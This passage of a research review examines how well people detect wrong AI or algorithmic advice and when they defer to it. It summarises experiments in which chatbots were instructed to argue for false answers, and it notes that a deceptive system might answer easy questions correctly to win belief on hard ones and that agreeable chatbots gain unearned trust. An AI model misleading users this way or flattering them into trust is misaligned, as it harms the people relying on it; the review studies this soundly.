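This means right answers made a better impression than wrong ones by only about three tenths of a standard deviation, so the two sets of impressions overlapped almost completely. Someone with this d′ who saw one right answer and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Review also only slightly reduced the share of wrong answers, from 25% of all the AI's answers to 22% of those participants accepted. Of the answers they rejected, 68% were right.

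Even a d′ of 0.31 may overstate how well participants examined the AI's answers, because the researchers did not record participants' own judgments before they saw those answers. Someone who ignored the AI and judged prices correctly 56% of the time would produce the same d′.

The estimate also depends on only 16 wrong verdicts, the total in the pool of listings. Cars with more obvious faults might have produced a higher figure. Participants received a fixed payment and never learned which of their decisions were correct, so they had neither a financial incentive to be accurate nor a chance to improve.

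#### What a d′ of 0.3 is worth

How useful such weak discrimination is depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. If 75% of answers are right, a reviewer should reject an answer only when wrong answers give the same impression at least three times as often as right ones do. With a d′ of 0.31, that almost never happens, so the reviewer would do best to accept every answer and be right 75% of the time.

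A reviewer with a d′ of 1.81, like the invented user who screens, could do much better. In a choice between two options, that reviewer would be right most often, about 86% of the time, by rejecting about 62% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

If accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer with a d′ of 0.31 would do best to reject everything. Judging answers one by one helps this reviewer only when accepting everything and rejecting everything would lead to about the same expected loss. With 75% of answers right, the two losses are equal when accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Even then, judging each answer would reduce the expected loss by only about 12%.

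#### Agreement as a false sign of accuracy

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether people could use information about how the AI reached its verdict. They had the AI judge each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and half saw all three. The researchers expected people to become more cautious when the verdict from the photographs contradicted the one from the technical details.

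Seeing such a contradiction barely changed how often participants overrode wrong answers (46.7%, compared with 46.2% when it was hidden). But seeing the two verdicts agree made them more likely to accept the combined verdict. Acceptance rose from 70.8% to 80.0% when that verdict was right and from 62.5% to 75.0% when it was wrong.

The agreement should not have reassured participants, because the researchers had arranged for the combined verdict to be right 75% of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Participants could not have known this, and in ordinary use agreement may well be a sign of accuracy. But all three verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake each time.

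Oracles that share training data or methods may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could falsely reassure users who compare their answers. A dissenting answer can also mislead. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which people relied on an AI less when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right.

### What combined accuracy leaves out

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. Mishra and colleagues report that the human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. This makes it harder to argue that people can screen machine advice, since a person who could reliably pick out the machine's errors should do better than the machine alone.

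In the used-car experiment, the AI alone was right 75% of the time, while participants who had its advice were right 63.9% of the time. By overriding the AI, they corrected errors in 9.7% of decisions and introduced new ones in 20.8%, a net loss of 11.1 percentage points.

An average like the one in the meta-analysis does not show whether people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. In newer experiments, researchers such as Mishra and colleagues count these two errors separately, which can change how readers interpret an improvement in accuracy.

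Participants who saw only the AI's combined verdict were right 61.8% of the time, while those who saw all three verdicts with written explanations were right 66.9% of the time. The second group was more accurate mainly because it followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. It corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Across the four versions of the display, d′ ranged only from 0.24 to 0.38.

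An organization that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would prefer the fuller display. That would be the right choice for pricing used cars, but the fuller display would make reviewers worse at stopping rare but disastrous answers.

### Giving every answer the same weight

People might fail to tell a machine's wrong answers from its right ones because they have no information that would expose the errors, or because they have such information and don't use it. *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Daschner, 2023) mentions Paul Meehl's classic "broken leg problem". A formula may correctly predict from a man's habits that he goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

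*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) tested whether people overrule an algorithm at the right times. Participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They sometimes had valuable "private information" that the algorithm lacked.

As the researchers expected, participants used "naïve advice weighting", which means they averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's and gave the algorithm about the same weight every time. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

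An invented example shows the problem with giving an algorithm's advice a constant weight. The algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. It is right about the second, but the first will sell 140 because of a local festival that only the manager knows about. The manager allows for the festival but otherwise guesses 20 units too low on both products, and so predicts 120 and 80.

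| Method | First product (true sales 140) | Second product (true sales 100) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the algorithm | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Follow the manager | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Average the two | 110 | 90 | 40 |
| Manager for the first, algorithm for the second | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Algorithm plus the effect of the festival | 140 | 100 | 0 |

In this example, every constant weight between 0 and 1 leaves a total error of 40. The manager does better by using a different weight for each product, and best by starting from the algorithm's number and adjusting it only for what the algorithm could not have known. Averaging adds the manager's ordinary guessing errors to the forecast and removes part of the useful correction for the festival.

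Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested two remedies. The first, "feature transparency", tells people what information the algorithm uses but not how it calculates the answer, and it reduced prediction error by 25%. In the example, the manager would learn that the algorithm uses price and past sales but not local events. The second remedy steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information. It reduced error by 34%.

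Both results are good news for human review, because they show that people can get better at choosing when to disagree with a machine. But the remedies depend on people having relevant information that the machine lacks and knowing that it lacks it. They would not help a manager notice that the algorithm had misread the past sales figures. A user who asks an oracle about a subject they know little about may have no such information to add.

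Trained professionals also have trouble combining their own evidence with a machine's. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The radiologists also failed to allow for overlap between the two, as when a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow on a scan.

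Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. That may produce the most accurate diagnoses overall, but no radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone.

### Where people do better

#### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of cars seems to have helped people catch wrong verdicts in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, although all the participants had some experience of buying or evaluating cars. An increase of one standard deviation in measured expertise raised the odds of overriding a wrong verdict by about 18%, enough to raise the share of errors that an average participant caught from about 39% to 43%. It is unclear whether the more expert participants also overrode more of the right verdicts. If they did, some of this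 modest gain would reflect general caution.

In Bogert and colleagues' crowd experiment, too, people seem to have noticed wrong advice mainly on easy photographs, where they could make a reasonable estimate of their own.

Both results fit Yaniv's earlier study of human advice, in which students who knew more history were somewhat better at telling helpful advice from misleading advice. This is a problem for the screening reply, because people who know a subject well have less need of an oracle.

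#### Seeing how uncertain an answer is

Advice can also include information that helps people judge it. *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* (Daschner and Obermaier, 2024) reports two online experiments on business forecasts in which some of the advice was "relatively bad", presumably meaning worse than the participant's own forecast.

In Daschner and Obermaier's first experiment, some participants received feedback on how good earlier advice had been. This feedback made them use later advice more, including the relatively bad advice. It covered only the advisor's past performance, so it could raise trust in the advisor without showing participants that the next forecast was poor.

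In the second experiment, some participants saw a range instead of a single number. For example, a sales forecast might be 900 to 1,100 units. The width can vary between forecasts, so people can take a very wide range as a warning about that particular answer. Daschner and Obermaier concluded that ranges might reduce the use of relatively bad advice, although the benefit was weaker when the ranges were less informative. Ranges would also not help users spot wrong answers that are precise and confident, which are the ones they most need to catch.

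#### Checking the answer

People should find it easiest to reject a wrong answer when they can check it themselves. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Mishra and colleagues, argue that information about an AI's reasoning is most useful when it lets people confirm or reject the answer. This may explain why the extra verdicts on the used cars did not help people find errors. The verdicts gave participants more of the model's opinions but no new facts about the car, such as what similar cars had sold for.

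Some checks require no outside facts. An earlier experiment, also cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A reader can notice that two statements contradict each other without knowing which one is false. But this check can't catch a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent.

People may skip even an easy check, as the lawyers who cited nonexistent cases did. In the fund experiment, participants could have found the better fund with one subtraction and one multiplication for each fund. Yet when Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the worse fund, nearly two thirds of people chose it. Many may not have realised that a simple calculation would settle the question, because the fees looked like a trade-off, with one fund charging less on each payment and the other charging less at the end. A check is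 easy only for someone who knows what to check, and a person asking for advice may not know that.

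## Do people learn from experience which machine to distrust?

People who cannot tell which of a machine's answers are wrong may still notice, over many answers, that it is often wrong, and stop relying on it. People can learn this about human advisors, sometimes without being told which answers were correct. But in recent experiments with chatbots, people changed how much they relied on a bad advisor only when researchers revealed the correct answers.

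### How people learn about an advisor

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and that advisors easily lose a good reputation.

Losing trust faster than gaining it can be reasonable. Suppose a judge knows that good advisors are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, but does not know which kind this advisor is. A right answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from a good advisor as from a poor one, while a wrong answer is four times as likely to come from a poor one. The advisor therefore needs four right answers to make up for one wrong answer.

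The judge can only do this sum after finding out which answers were wrong. Without ground-truth feedback (being told the correct answer after deciding), the judge has to rely on other clues. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants guessed historical dates with the help of an advisor's best guess and range, and Jones and colleagues describe three clues they may have used. If the question is when the US Constitution was signed (1787), an advisor whose range runs from 1100 to 2020 clearly doesn't know. A guess of 1450 is implausible. A guess of 1778 may jog the judge's own memory, which makes the advisor seem competent.

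#### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed another way to learn without feedback. A judge who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that an advisor who disagrees is wrong, and can trust that advisor less in future. Judges learn much less from a disagreement when they are only guessing.

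On a question with two options, suppose the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. The table applies the formula to a good advisor and a poor one.

| Judge is right | Agrees with an advisor who is right 80% of the time | Agrees with an advisor who is right 60% of the time |
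|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 77% | 59% |
| 70% of the time | 62% | 54% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

A judge who knows the subject can tell the two advisors apart by how often each agrees with the judge's own answers. This doesn't work if the judge is guessing, because each advisor will then agree half the time. Giving more weight to agreement on answers the judge is confident about helps if those answers are usually right.

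Pescetelli and Yeung tested this idea with 46 people, who judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Two of the four virtual advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

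The more accurate advisors influenced people more, whether or not people received feedback. This is impressive because, at those accuracy rates, participants would have agreed with a good advisor about 62 times in 100 and with a poor one 54 times. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each, they could have missed a moderate one.

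Judging an advisor by how often it agrees with them misleads people when it makes the same mistakes they do. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, mostly because it contradicted the participant's errors. Another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time, because it usually repeated those errors.

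Without feedback, participants rated the agreeable advisors as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did affect how much the advice influenced them, but less than agreement did. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings more than agreement did, although agreement still affected them. Advisors who usually agreed also had more influence when they disagreed. Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, later found moderate evidence that people treat agreement as a sign of good advice when they have no feedback. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could therefore gain trust that its accuracy does not justify.

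### Chatbots with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The researchers had chosen questions that people found hard, and the students got 49% right.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. After each conversation, they answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

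The advisor's record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the right answer four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's first answer to a question the student had been unsure about. Whatever its record, it was right about half the time on this question. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The table shows how often students adopted the advisor's answer to the last question.

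| Advisor's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got feedback, they relied less on an advisor that had always been wrong. But most still adopted its next answer, even though anyone who expected a fifth wrong answer should have kept their own. The students were unsure of their first answers, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have changed them anyway. Even the advisor with the worst record persuaded a significantly larger share than that.

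Without feedback, the advisor's record made no difference. Students' trust was high from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and to trust the advisor more as it proved itself. With feedback, trust fell if the advisor made mistakes. On earlier questions where the always-wrong advisor disagreed with the student, it persuaded the student 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

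#### Distrust without better screening

People who learn that an advisor is unreliable become less willing to accept its answers overall. They might also get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, if distrust leads them to examine its arguments more closely. Jones and colleagues tested this by comparing how persuasive the advisor was on the last question when it argued for the truth and when it argued for a falsehood.

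In the first experiment, true answers were not generally more persuasive than false ones. If anything, false answers persuaded students slightly more often (82%, compared with 76% for true ones). The always-wrong advisor's record did not make students more discerning either. Judging by how far students' confidence moved, true claims had less of an advantage over false ones when they came from the always-wrong advisor than when they came from the always-right one. The groups were small, but the result does not support the idea that distrust leads people to check more carefully.

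### Arguing against a confident, correct belief

In the first two experiments, students knew little about the last question, so they had little basis for rejecting bad advice. The third experiment, with 420 students, gave them a stronger basis by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. This experiment was also the first of the three to assign students at random to feedback or no feedback. Half the students had no conversation with the advisor and saw only a one-message hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

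| Type of advice | Feedback | Gave in after a good record | Gave in after a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

An advisor's record mattered a great deal when people received feedback. Without feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong did slightly better in conversation than the one that had always been right, though the difference was not significant.

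In conversation, feedback cut the bad advisor's success from 48% to 21% but raised the good advisor's from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the good advisor's. The good advisor with feedback is the closest any of the experiments comes to a reliable oracle that gives one bad answer. Two thirds of the students who had watched this advisor be right four times gave up a correct belief they had held with near certainty.

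Those students were acting reasonably. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An advisor that has just been right four times out of four looks like a better guide than a person's own confidence, and following it would usually help.

Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, at 42% overall compared with 17%. But the advisor's record did not have a significantly larger effect in conversation. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that students were learning how well the advisor's answers predicted the truth, as they might with a weather forecast, rather than building a relationship with the advisor.

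### Human and machine advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared human advisors with GPT-5. They recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them act as advisors. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and their advisor was right either every time or half the time.

Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's first answer. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, the model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

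So people learned more from the machine's record than from a person's, possibly because they expect machines to behave more consistently. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the human advisors undermined their good records by explaining right answers badly, since they often knew no more about the question than the person they advised. Even when arguing for the truth, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The model did so in about 5%.

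The human advisors' weakness made their wrong answers easier to catch, since an advisor that can make a good case for anything gives listeners fewer reasons to doubt its false claims. On the last question, people accepted 65% of the human advisors' true claims and 33% of their false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the language model. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.83 for the human advisors and 0.44 for the model. The experiment was too small to establish that these differ, but the direction is a bad sign for the screening reply.

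### Noticing errors and following anyway

People caught some falsehoods without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions students felt confident about, the advisor changed students' minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With bare hints, the truth lost this advantage (25% for true answers and 32% for false ones), so something in the conversation must have helped students recognize the weaker arguments.

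This comparison is flawed because all the true claims came from the advisor with the good record and all the false ones from the advisor with the bad record. To separate the effect of a claim's truth from that of the advisor's record, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with language models in which the record could not have revealed whether the claim was true. True claims persuaded people 81% of the time and false ones 71%. That is a d′ of about 0.32, almost the same as in the used-car experiment.

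How well people screened advice depended mostly on how confident they were in their first answer. At 50% confidence, the estimated chance of correcting a wrong answer was 83%, and the chance of talking someone out of a correct one was 82%, so true claims had an advantage of about one percentage point. At 90% confidence, those chances fell to 77% and 60%, and the advantage grew to 17 points. Higher confidence therefore mainly protected people who were right. People did screen advice at that level, but they gave only 21% of their answers with that much confidence.

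The models' behavior may explain some of the advantage that true claims had. Language models gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. When a model did this in a disagreement, its success rate fell from 71% to 8%. Without these cases, the pooled advantage of true claims fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, so users of newer models may not get this help.

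When students received no feedback, rejecting an advisor's false claims in the earlier conversations did not make them less likely to believe the same advisor on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

Even students who reached that conclusion often failed to act on it. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and correctly reported that it was wrong more often than the others, but it still persuaded 61% of them. Without feedback, students also noticed that the always-right advisor made fewer errors than the other two, yet they followed all three equally.

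Students in the first experiment also could not tell why the always-wrong advisor was wrong. They gave almost the same rating to two explanations for its false statements, that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The second explanation was true. The difference matters to someone using an oracle because a machine that makes honest mistakes may still be safe to use on easy questions, while one that is trying to mislead may answer those correctly so that users believe it on harder ones.

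Students who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly more resistant. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, particularly when it came in the advisor's opening message, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so they cannot say that it caused people to agree.

### How far the chatbot results apply

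The strongest finding, that a record has no effect without feedback, comes from students at one American university. The fourth experiment used a broader sample but gave everyone feedback, so it could not test this finding. None of the participants were paid for being right, and each had only five short conversations in a single session. People who use the same system for months may learn things about it that these students could not.

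The design also prevented the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung described. Jones and colleagues arranged for every advisor to agree with the student on exactly two of the first four questions, and for the student to have been right on two of the four, so the rate of agreement gave no information about the advisor. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of whether people learn from the arguments themselves, but it also makes learning harder than it is in everyday use.

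Agreement would probably not have helped these students much anyway. If 45% of a person's most confident answers are wrong, by the formula above, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with those answers only two percentage points more often than one who is right 60% of the time. The questions were deliberately difficult, though, and people's confidence is a better guide on subjects they know.

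The researchers also instructed the advisors to persuade. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake may defend it less forcefully, and may drop it when the user objects. On the other hand, a system that can choose which falsehood to tell might be more persuasive than one that must defend an assigned answer. The high persuasion rates are therefore a more direct warning about oracles that try to mislead than about ones that only make mistakes.

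### Why feedback is often missing

Participants who received feedback learned the truth within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why such feedback is unusual outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of advice on diet or investments may take years to appear, and other causes also affect them. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is turned down cannot tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Some questions, such as those about history or politics, may never have a settled answer.

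Users of an oracle would have all these problems, and the rarity of its errors would make them worse. Suppose an oracle is wrong once in 100 answers and its user eventually learns the truth about one answer in ten. The user will see about one error in every 1,000 questions. Fifty checked answers without a mistake may reassure users more than they should, because a machine that is wrong 6% of the time would produce such a run about once in 22 attempts. The answers that users can check are also likely to be the easier ones, so a good record on them may be a poor guide to the rest.

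### Following a robot that has already erred

People can sometimes see a machine's mistakes for themselves. In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes (*Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, Turlock Journal, 2026).

About 300 students followed a guide robot through a virtual copy of a real laboratory, according to a Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. The robot took a wrong turn twice and told them so each time. Then a fire or a shooting began, simulated with the smell of smoke and warm air or with recorded screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it, and 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.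 The figure was 69% when the robot looked human and 49% when it did not.

Earlier work found a similar result with a physical robot. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock building fire in which people followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" that had already proved unreliable, including some people whom the researchers had told that it had broken down.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned a model after seeing it err. But those participants chose between the model and their own judgment in advance and without time pressure, whereas the students had to decide in seconds while the robot told them what to do. The Merced researchers think that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them look to others for support, which becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning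 companion.

The 59% does not measure how much the two wrong turns damaged the students' trust, which would require a comparison with a robot that had made no mistakes. Some students might also have ignored the wrong turns because finding a room and finding a fire exit seemed like different skills, or followed the robot because that appeared to be the point of the experiment. They do seem to have taken the danger seriously, since all of them fled to safety or hid when the robot shut down. They could work out what to do without the robot, but most had not done so while it was giving directions.

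## When do people adopt a machine's answer outright?

Wholesale deference means adopting a machine's answer unchanged in place of one's own judgment. The students who followed the robot past a safe exit deferred in this way. People did so fairly rarely in the judge-advisor experiments that Helmer and colleagues combined, but it seems to be much more common when people ask a chatbot questions.

A group can give advice a high average weight without anyone adopting it outright. Suppose a machine's answer is 100 units too high, and ten people who would otherwise have been right give it an average weight of 0.6. If each of them moves 60 units toward the machine's answer, all ten have kept part of their own estimate. The average is also 0.6 if six people adopt the answer and four ignore it, but then six are wrong by the full 100 units and the other four are still right.

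People are more likely to adopt a machine's answer outright in ordinary chatbot use, because they often have no answer of their own before they ask and many answers cannot be averaged. For example, someone can compromise between distances of 400 and 600 kilometres, but not between a Fiat and a Toyota.

Adoption also doesn't show how much the person thought about the advice. One person may work through the machine's explanation and find it convincing, while another copies the answer without reading the explanation. Most experiments record only the final answer, which is the same in both cases.

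### Automation bias

Researchers studied this kind of deference in aviation long before chatbots and called it automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

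Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

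These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They performed better overall than the students without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12.

Skitka considered two explanations for why people follow a computer's instruction when the gauges contradict it. They may never look at the gauges, or they may look but trust the computer more. Counting errors cannot distinguish between these explanations, because people press the same button in both cases.

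### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool for part of a problem while still thinking about the whole, such as doing a sum on a calculator. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total.

Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

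Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants then typed their own answer. The table shows how often those who consulted the chatbot gave its answer when it was correct and when it was wrong, along with the d′ calculated from those two rates.

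| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

In the first experiment, people followed four out of five of the chatbot's wrong answers. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of them would have made the same tempting mistake alone. A comparison group without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

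Participants with access to the chatbot got 71.0% of puzzles right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include the almost half of puzzles on which they never consulted it. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, consulting it raised a person's chance of answering correctly by about 46 percentage points when it was right and lowered that chance by about 27 points when the chatbot was wrong.

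Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the group without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

#### Time pressure and incentives

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, it reduced them from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People with a correct chatbot and a time limit therefore still did better than people with neither. The negative d′ in the table may be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how selectively people followed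 the chatbot.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often. This means they were better at screening the advice, not just more cautious, though they still followed most of the wrong answers.

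The improvement may not carry over well to an oracle. All the puzzles had the same kind of tempting wrong answer, and the chatbot always gave it, so feedback could teach people to distrust the first answer that came to mind. People who received the bonus and feedback also did better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot (64.2% correct, compared with 42.4%), so part of the gain probably came from solving the puzzles better. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

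#### Who surrenders

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation of additional trust. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test resisted wrong answers better. So did people who enjoy effortful thinking, although this was clear only in the pooled data.

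### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer rather than give a doubtful answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could leave any question blank or say they did not know.

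The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In the first experiment (1a), participants could send each question to the model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used wrong answers recorded from it earlier. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Experiment 4 showed the model's answer automatically.

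| Experiment | Said "I don't know" without AI | Said "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
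| 4, payment, with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it must also have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, because the share of right answers fell by 18 percentage points in experiment 2 without payment. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Payment reduced requests for advice somewhat, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3, and people with access to the AI gave more right answers. But it did little to restore "I don't know" answers. Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, people lost an average of about 1.3 cents per question without AI and about 6.4 cents with it.

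The experiment with automatic advice matters because search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers that nobody requested. People in that experiment received the AI's advice without asking for it, yet they said "I don't know" about as rarely as people who had to ask.

#### What the film questions can show

Step 3.5 Flash was weaker than other models available at the time. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question, about which vehicle a character drives. The experiments therefore show how people treat wrong answers but don't measure how often a good model would give them.

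The scoring may also have exaggerated the fall in right answers. For the question about the vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so a vague guess could be marked right while someone who copied the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, would be marked wrong.

Delegating to an AI can be sensible, given what a person has reason to believe, even if it turns out badly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' deference cannot have been sensible delegation, because the AI was almost always wrong. But participants did not know that. They had no feedback and did not know which model they were using, and many had probably found chatbots reliable on similar questions.

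*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern with questions that were not designed to fool the AI. It examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence, the kind on which an organisation would most want a human opinion. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the 46 items it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. Seeing the model's output directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

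### Advice from several AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 yes-or-no predictions. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and a language model wrote its explanations.

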